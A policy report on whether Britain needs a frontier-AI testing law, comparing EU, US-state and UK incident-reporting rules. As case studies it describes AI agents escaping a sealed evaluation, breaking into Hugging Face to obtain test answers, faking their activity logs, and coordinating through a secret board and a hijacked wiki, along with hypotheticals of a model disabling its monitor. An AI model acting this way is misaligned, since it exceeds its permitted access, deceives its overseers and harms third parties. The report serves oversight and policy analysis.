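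Incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, revived the question of compulsory testing. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Ten days later, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Their main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress, so their law would cover many more systems than frontier models. Alex Sobel, who chairs that committee, also wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers supported the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach.

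### What MPs found missing

The most detailed case for a law on frontier models is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee had questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees on 13 October, and then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five of the ten gaps the committee found concern the testing and release of models. The EU and US states have filled some of them.

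| Gap in Britain | Closest EU rule | Closest US state rule |
|---|---|---|
| No legal power to get access to models | Article 92, normally after release | None |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Outside evaluators, for signatories to the Code | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| No evidence of safety required before release | Evaluations, and a model report for signatories | Published summary of the developer's own assessments |
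| No compulsory incident reports | Reports to the AI Office | Reports to state authorities |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Commission can restrict or recall it | New York and Illinois can object to missing paperwork or fees, but not to a dangerous model |

If testers can demand access to a model but nobody has the power to halt it, the developer still decides how to respond to their findings. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when official and company assessments differ, as they would if AISI got Model A to answer 8% of the prohibited requests and the developer's own team got it to answer only 3%. The committee thinks a government that answers to Parliament should ultimately make such decisions, whereas the EU's Code leaves them to the developer in the first instance.

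AISI would also need new powers to verify testing, because it has no right to check whether a company did the 200 hours of safeguard tests it promised. The committee also sees a business opportunity, since Britain already has many of the experts and could sell AI assurance to other countries.

Requiring evidence before release would shift work from AISI to developers, who would have to make a case that a model was safe enough before launching it. At present a developer can launch a model in Britain unless its own rules or another country's law stop it, and AISI has to find any danger in whatever time it gets. No set of tests can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so a law would have to define how much evidence is enough.

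The committee makes recommendations on all ten gaps but thinks no single approach is enough. It suggests five that may be needed together: targeted laws on known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would be the biggest change for developers. British employers already have a similar duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and the courts decide what that means in each case. Such a duty can cover new technology without constant amendment, but a developer might not learn what the duty required until after an accident.

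### Should AISI become the regulator?

The committee proposes a regulator separate from AISI. ControlAI would instead make AISI the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier models but would give AISI no role in regulation.

Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would help it keep developers' trust. But the benefit shrinks if AISI has to pass its findings to the regulator, because developers' lawyers will care where the findings end up, whoever collects them. A new regulator would also need some of the few people who understand frontier models, and AISI already employs many of them. The most practical arrangement is probably for the regulator to issue orders and AISI to do the technical work. A law could then let AISI keep its research findings to itself,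 unless it found a severe danger that the developer had not fixed.

### What the government has offered instead

On 12 October 2026 ministers announced security measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government will use frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. Two pilots have already helped find and fix more than 1,000. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Ministers will also "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI, including AI systems that escape human control.

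None of these measures creates a duty for developers. The closest is a plan to look at how near misses could be identified and reported. Ministers will work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that a hospital using an AI agent might have to report a near miss while the agent's developer might not. Narayan asked developers not to release a system if they can't adequately control its risks. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but gave no date.

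Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further in tone on 30 November. He told MPs that AISI had written to him the day before, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He then set out four principles, which appear in the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026):

- people must be able to control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and intervene;
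- developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly;
- independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risks;
- governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI while reducing its dangers.

Burnham wants other countries to agree to principles like these in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. That agreement is to come before any British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

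The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. A British law written first might also clash with whatever the G20 agrees. But a compact between governments would not bind companies, any more than the Bletchley declaration did. Each country, including Britain, would need its own legislation to make independent checks compulsory. The plan therefore postpones the question of a British law and leaves Burnham asking other governments to support checks that Britain does not require.

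### Could a law cost Britain access?

In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). Giving the government's main argument against acting alone, he said it "would be counterproductive" if Britain took a legal step and lost access to frontier models as a result (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

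These are two separate arguments, and the second is largely right. A criminal abroad can attack a British hospital with a model that nobody sells in Britain. The business committee, which wants a law, accepts that most leading models come from companies outside British jurisdiction, and worries about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A law would therefore be incomplete, but Britain could still set conditions for companies that want British customers, as the EU does for its own market.

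It is harder to say whether developers would give up those customers. Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, whose economy is roughly five times as large. California's economy is only slightly larger than Britain's, but several leading developers are headquartered there and could hardly avoid its law by refusing to sell to Californians.

The EU provides the best evidence so far, and it mostly counts against Reynolds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code of Practice and eventually published training summaries. Meta refused to sign but did not withdraw from Europe. Companies may usually respond to an unwelcome duty by complying late.

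Some companies have delayed or withheld products in the EU, however. Google launched its Bard chatbot in Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta decided not to release an image-processing model in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. It still planned to release the model in Britain, which has almost the same data protection law. This suggests that uncertainty about a law deters companies more than the law itself, and that a short British statute with fixed deadlines would be less likely to drive them away than a broad one.

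Neither the EU nor any US state makes developers wait for government testers before a launch, so nobody knows exactly how developers would react if Britain did, but the costs give some idea. Suppose the company behind Model A earns 4% of its $10 billion revenue in Britain, or $400 million a year. If a compulsory test delayed the British launch by four weeks, the company would lose at most about $31 million, and probably much less because customers would keep paying for its older models. Leaving Britain would cost it $400 million every year, so it would be far more likely to launch late than to leave.

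Delay also matters, because British companies would get new models after their American competitors, and people defending British networks might get them after attackers do. Reynolds's argument would be stronger if he warned of a month's delay instead of a complete loss of access.

He could also argue that avoiding legislation did not protect Britain, since the White House interrupted AISI's access in September 2026 even though no British law had provoked it. A law might still make such interruptions more likely, because President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. It could also weaken AISI's relationships with developers. A developer that now gives the institute extra time and technical help might give it only what the law required.

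### What a small statute would add

Campaigners have proposed laws that differ in scope. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, MLex reported. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to be able to direct AI companies during an emergency, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can't fill this role without new powers.

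A minimal law for testing and disclosure could have three parts:

1. A developer would give AISI access to a frontier model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, 20 working days before releasing it in Britain.
2. It would send the regulator the safety framework and model report that it had prepared for the EU, or equivalent documents if it had not signed the Code.
3. If AISI found a severe danger that the developer had not fixed, the regulator could postpone the British release for up to 30 days, and the developer could appeal to a court.

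The law could use the EU's definition of a systemic-risk model. Developers would then not have to make a separate calculation for Britain, and the law would cover powerful models that fall below the American states' threshold.

The second part would be a very small burden on developers. AISI would also learn what a company had already tested, and could spend its 20 days on something else.

The first part would have greater drawbacks in a dispute like the one in September. It would not have given AISI access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. If OpenAI had wanted to sell GPT-6 Sol in Britain from its launch on 22 September, it would have had to choose between following the British law and following the White House's request. If it had waited until Washington reportedly relented on 11 October and then given AISI 20 working days, British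 customers would have got the model in the second week of November, almost seven weeks late.

Ministers could avoid a delay like that if the law let them waive the test for a particular model and made them publish their reasons. AISI would still sometimes miss a test, but Parliament would know and could ask whether the minister was right, whereas today the public may learn of a missed test only if a newspaper finds out.

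The power to postpone a release is harder to justify. If AISI found a way past Model A's filter on 17 February 2027, the regulator could postpone the British launch until the company had fixed the flaw. But the company could still release the model everywhere else on 1 March, and a gang in another country could use it against a British hospital the same day. The order would protect Britain properly only if the company delayed the launch worldwide, or if the AI Office acted on the same evidence. Britain could reasonably start by requiring access and documents, and add a power to postpone releases once other governments were ready to use their own powers at the same time.

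## Reporting incidents

The EU and California also require developers to tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong with a model. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. In July 2025, only the EU and China had such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Britain has no reporting duty specific to AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test.

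The rules were first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the break-in, but California officials said the state's law didn't require a report. This is mostly because the EU and California define an incident differently.

### What counts as an incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

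- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, to what counts as a serious incident. The Commission's non-binding guidelines also include cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has drafted more detailed guidance on the term "serious incident", but Freshfields notes that it covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and not incidents under Article 55.

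The three states share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

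Suppose Model A gives a user dangerously wrong advice about combining two medicines, and the user dies. In the EU, this is a serious incident if the advice contributed to the death. Under the US state laws, it is not a critical safety incident, because nobody stole the weights, the developer didn't lose control of the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

If Model A secretly disables the software that monitors it and an engineer notices before anything else happens, none of the EU's four outcomes has occurred. The states might require a report if the company accepts that the episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

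### Deadlines and recipients

The Code sets deadlines for reporting incidents that depend on the type of harm, whereas the AI Act doesn't specify a number of days. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the Code's deadlines.

| Where | Trigger | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Confidential |
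| EU, under the Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same | Confidential |
| EU, under the Code | Death | Same | 10 days | Same | Confidential |
| EU, under the Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations | Same | 15 days | Same | Confidential |
| California | Critical safety incident | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Confidential; anonymised yearly report |
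| New York | Critical safety incident | Developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | No duty to publish |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Developer knows enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Confidential; anonymised yearly report from 2029 |
| California and Illinois | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer discovers the risk | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | No duty to publish |
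| UK, data protection law | Personal data breach likely to put people at risk | Organisation responsible for the data becomes aware of it | 72 hours | Data protection regulator | Organisation must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| UK, network security law | Incident that substantially affects an essential or digital service | Service provider becomes aware of it | 72 hours | Regulator for that sector | Regulator may tell the public |

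The Code's deadlines also apply when the developer has good reason to suspect that its model caused the harm. The entry for New York's deadline is based on the governor's signing memo of December 2025, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the final law kept the 72-hour deadline.

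When a reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose that on 8 April 2027 engineers at Model A's developer find that an agent running on the model has copied a supplier's confidential files and altered its own activity log to hide this. By that evening they have good reason to think this is a critical safety incident. The company's safety board studies the case and reaches the same conclusion on 20 April.

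- Illinois must have its report by 11 April, 72 hours after the engineers' discovery.
- The EU's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach ends on 13 April.
- New York's deadline is 23 April if the clock starts with the board's decision.
- California's is also 23 April if the company "discovered" the incident on 8 April, but 5 May if it did so only when the board decided.

A slow internal investigation therefore delays the reporting deadline in New York, and perhaps in California, but not in Illinois. If the agent had been running on Model B, which is below the states' compute threshold, only the EU deadline would normally apply.

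The EU reports are also much longer. The first one covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The developer can leave gaps if it says what it doesn't yet know. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report, which must include a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

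A state report needs little more than the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. California also asks whether the incident involved internal use, and IRMI, an insurance research company, lists the same item for New York. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the state's online portal, which members of the public can also use. California can pass reports to its legislature, its governor or the federal government. Its first anonymised summary of reports is due by 1 January 2027.

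### What British law still covers

The two British laws in the table usually require the victim of an attack to report it, not the developer whose model carried it out. If an agent built on Model A stole patient records from a hospital in Leeds, the hospital would have to notify the data protection regulator. The developer would have to do so only if it was itself legally responsible for the data, for example if the agent had leaked conversations from the developer's own customers.

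Many incidents would fall outside both laws. In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. If the same thing happened to a British portal that held no personal data and kept running, OpenAI would have no clear duty to tell anyone.

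The law firm DAC Beachcroft says the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring more digital services and suppliers under the network rules and require more incident reports. That would help with attacks on those services but still leave developers out unless ministers changed the bill.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation of how well they could hack. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

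| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity by its agents |
| June to July | Agents gain internet access and break into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that an autonomous AI agent has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
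| 10 August | A California official says the breach didn't have to be reported |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, publish an outside investigation |

The California broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face found the intruders and shut them out by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The outside investigation found that about 1,200 agents had found a secret message board, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company responded.

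#### Was it reportable in the EU?

The first difficulty is that Article 55 applies to models on the EU market, and TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on an internal research model that it never released. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development of models that are not on the market. That exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test. "Real-world testing" most naturally means a test that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI planned no such test.

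The unreleased model alone would therefore be a weak basis for a duty to report. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger one, provided OpenAI had put it on the EU market by July. A serious incident can result "indirectly" from a system, so the duty could apply even if Sol was not the main cause.

Commentators also disagree about whether the harm was serious enough to make the attack reportable. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and Hugging Face's losses were probably too small to count as serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the attack was reportable, although similar incidents in future may not be.

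Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion seems right for OpenAI, because OpenAI has signed the Code. A break-in at another company's servers is plainly a cyberattack, and one by hundreds of agents is serious even if they took little of value. But a developer that hasn't signed could make a respectable case for not reporting such a break-in by arguing that only the Act's four outcomes count.

The reporting period began when OpenAI learned that its models were involved, which was 21 July at the latest, so the first report was due by 26 July. The irregular activity in May doesn't change that date, since the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened. It matters only if the agents' earlier behaviour was itself a serious incident, which is hard to argue without any of the listed harms. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone in July, but the duty to report had applied for almost a year.

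#### How the AI Office found out

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *EU AI Regulation Enters the “Substantive Enforcement” Stage*, in Chinese). A Commission official had given a different account on 31 July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission privately about their incidents before the public heard of them (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*).

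The official's account is the better evidence, because the Commission knows what its own staff received and had no obvious reason to say OpenAI had warned it if OpenAI hadn't. Bastians and Herbosch also write that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. Benifei may have been describing how Parliament and the public found out. So OpenAI most likely told the AI Office privately before 21 July, within the five days.

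But a private warning may not count as a full incident report. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about a separate OpenAI incident, known as "RubyGems", and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report. In the Hugging Face case, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

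#### Was it reportable in the states?

Only California's law was in force. It clearly covers unreleased models, since its test is training compute and not release.

No death or injury followed, so only the fourth category, deception, remains. Arnold and Llerena went through its elements in July and thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but nobody had yet said publicly whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. The hardest element was whether the behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, since this attack hurt nobody and cost little.

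The August investigation considerably strengthened the case for the first element, because agents that fake their logs are deceiving the people who monitor them. The last element is still open to argument, but the state's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The attack may be good evidence of what more capable agents could do to a power grid.

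California took the other view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The outside investigation had not yet come out. A report to the state would have been due by 5 August if the reporting period began on 21 July. Snow's reading is defensible, but the case was closer than his answer suggested. With a report, the state could have judged the risk from OpenAI's evidence instead of from news stories.

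New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same doubts would arise there after January, only with 72 hours to resolve them.

#### And in Britain?

OpenAI had no duty to report to any British authority. Hugging Face would have had to notify the data protection regulator if the agents had reached British users' personal data in a way that put those users at risk. The network security rules would have applied only if Hugging Face counted as a covered digital service and the attack had substantially affected it.

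### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment. TNW, citing Reuters, reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

OpenAI then filed an incident report with the Commission. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it came without undue delay. Nobody has explained which type of incident it was, either. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm.

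If taking over someone else's website counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report it after learning that its agents were involved. Otherwise the Code sets no deadline, and OpenAI may have reported as a precaution, which would have been sensible a month after the Commission gained the power to fine it. Other developers can therefore learn very little from the filing about where the threshold lies.

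A swarm of agents that sets up its own communication channel is worrying even if nobody loses money. The agents on the wiki did roughly what the agents in the Hugging Face attack did on their message board before the break-in. A regulator that had learned of the wiki in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company, could have asked OpenAI how it monitored them.

### Anthropic's disclosures

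After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. On 30 July it reported that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) explains that a setup error had given the models internet access, although they had been told they were in a closed simulation. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Its study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), judged the models reckless but found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

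These cases fit the state definition even less well than OpenAI's. Nobody was hurt, and the fourth category can't apply because there was no deception. Under the Code, however, unauthorised entry into three organisations looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, if the models were on the EU market. The Commission official's statement of 31 July indicates that Anthropic, like OpenAI, told the AI Office before it told the public.

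Anthropic learned of the three break-ins only because it searched for them. Every deadline in the table except the British ones depends on what the developer knows, so a company that never searches its logs may never have to report anything. Google was less forthcoming. Its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test run by an outside laboratory, and according to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public almost two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google said the model had guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test.

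### What nobody has to report

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. If engineers cut off an agent a minute before it reached a hospital's network, neither the EU nor the states would normally require a report. The Code requires information on near misses only when they may be connected to a serious incident that the developer is already reporting.

Developers also don't have to report most strange behaviour that causes no harm. The states require them to report deception only if it demonstrates a higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether an event reveals a new risk until someone has investigated it, and that reports are supposed to prompt that investigation.

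California and the EU each leave a different gap in the reporting of incidents with models used internally. California covers incidents with unreleased models, but only the few kinds on its list. The EU's list is longer, but it is doubtful that it applies to models that never reach the market. Companies often run their most capable models internally first, with fewer safeguards, so regulators may be least likely to hear about the incidents they could learn the most from.

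### Proposals to widen the rules

OpenAI has called for a broader law in California. In August it proposed that developers monitor their models for potential serious incidents and report them, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would cover behaviour that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

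GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, would extend reporting to near misses and to all incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Sufficiently serious cases would need an independent investigation, which could examine the questions that OpenAI kept off limits in August. GovAI also wants better ways to trace an agent to its developer. This would have helped Hugging Face, which knew that an AI agent had attacked it but had to wait for OpenAI to say whose it was.

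The table applies the current rules and the two proposals to real and invented events.

| Event | State laws now | EU Code now | OpenAI's proposal | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | No, according to California | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| Claude models enter three organisations | No | Yes, if the models were on the EU market | Yes | Yes |
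| Engineers stop Model A just before it enters a hospital network | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Model A hides its mistakes from its developer, with no effect outside the company | Only if it shows higher catastrophic risk | No | No | Only if it counts as a near miss |

OpenAI's version would fix the most embarrassing gap by covering attacks on outsiders before anyone gets hurt. But it would leave out agents that organise among themselves or deceive their developer, which may be early signs of the same problem.

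State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill's definition of an incident included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, which describes the attack well. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI and the state could have had much the same argument about risk.

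On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). But SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in statute, so agencies can't rewrite the definition on their own. Arnold and Llerena propose giving regulators a narrow power to change it, since events that look surprising today may soon become routine.

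### Would more reports bury regulators?

California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state doesn't want a report under SB 53 each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That is a fair concern. METR found in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If 1% of the 141,000 runs that Anthropic searched had contained an attempt to cheat, a duty to report each of those runs would have produced 1,410 reports, and officials could easily have missed the three break-ins among them.

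Reporting rules in other fields have led companies to over-report. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Britain's regulator received about 500 calls a week reporting breaches, roughly a third of which didn't need to be reported. Companies could be fined heavily for failing to report a breach, but not for reporting too much. AI developers would have the same incentive, and their reports would take more expertise to read.

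But there are few developers, and a regulator need not require urgent reports of all misbehaviour. If the trigger had been unauthorised access to somebody else's system, Anthropic's review would have produced only a handful of urgent reports, which a regulator could manage. The regulator could also require a prompt report when a model deliberately evades monitoring, which is rarer and more serious than ordinary cheating.

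Companies could report less urgent events in a periodic summary. Arnold and Llerena favour this for many incidents, and would let companies combine and anonymise them. During an emergency, a company could send a short notice and add the details once it had contained the problem. Large developers already send California quarterly summaries on internal use, and the state could require them to include counts of near misses by type, with a few examples. Model A's developer would then report in one line that agents had tried to leave their test environment 40 times between April and June, and describe the two attempts that came closest to succeeding.

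Developers would still have a reason not to look too hard for problems, since each one they found could bring bad publicity or a fine. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which protect a company that reports early and candidly. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which is not their regulator, and those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports a year, nearly all about events in which nobody was hurt.

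Aviation's protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and an AI version would need similar limits. It would make little sense to excuse a developer for an attack on a hospital just because it reported the attack promptly. Protection makes more sense in cases like Anthropic's in July, when the company searched its old test runs without being told to and found break-ins it might otherwise never have noticed.

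## What happens when a developer does not comply

A developer that hides an incident or breaks its own safety framework faces very different consequences in the three jurisdictions. The European Commission can fine it hundreds of millions of dollars and take its model off the market. California can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Britain has no penalty for skipping a safety test, though its regulators can punish some of the resulting harm.

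### The EU's steps

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to Wilson Sonsini. If those don't settle its concerns, the EU can use its formal powers.

| Step | What the EU can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents, such as test logs or the model report | Answer fully, or risk a fine |
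| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model | Give access, or risk a fine |
| Demand for measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to meet its duties or reduce a serious risk | Offer commitments instead |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit the model's availability or take it off the market | Challenge the decision in the EU's courts |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, then appeal |

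The Commission doesn't have to go through every step. It can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer even if the model turns out to be safe.

Suppose the AI Office decides in June 2027 that Model A's answer filter is too weak, and opens talks about measures. The company could offer to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers until it builds a better filter. The Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the case. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules. A settlement would probably be the quickest way to make Model A safer, but the public would learn less about what went wrong than from a contested case.

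The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with annual turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with turnover of €50 million, it would be 30% of a year's turnover. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a small company is unlikely to be fined close to that amount for late paperwork.

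### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office titled its first requests, of 24 August 2026, "Simple request for information", as Mätzler notes. The Commission can't fine a company just for ignoring one of these. It first has to send another request, and can fine the company if it doesn't answer that one, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

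Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv what the Commission had asked leading developers, apart from its questions on copyright:

- how they stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Some leading developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months. A developer that got no letter in August therefore can't assume that the AI Office has no concerns about it.

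The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By late November it had also asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It asked, too, about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

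On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal proceeding against either company, although some commentators already call the requests an investigation.

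Both companies could invoke the AI Act's research exemption, because their agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts questioned that reading in October. The timing is also a problem for the Commission, because the attack on Hugging Face and the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before it gained the power to fine. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that, after that, either company had still not dealt with the risks in models it was selling in the EU.

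### Is the AI Office too small and too slow?

In July 2026 the AI Office's unit for evaluating leading models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Code's drafters expected at most 15 companies to have systemic-risk models. With 15, the unit would have two or three people per company to cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had warned the Commission that the office's resources didn't match its tasks. The office had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. It can now compel access, but it still needs staff with the skills to evaluate the models.

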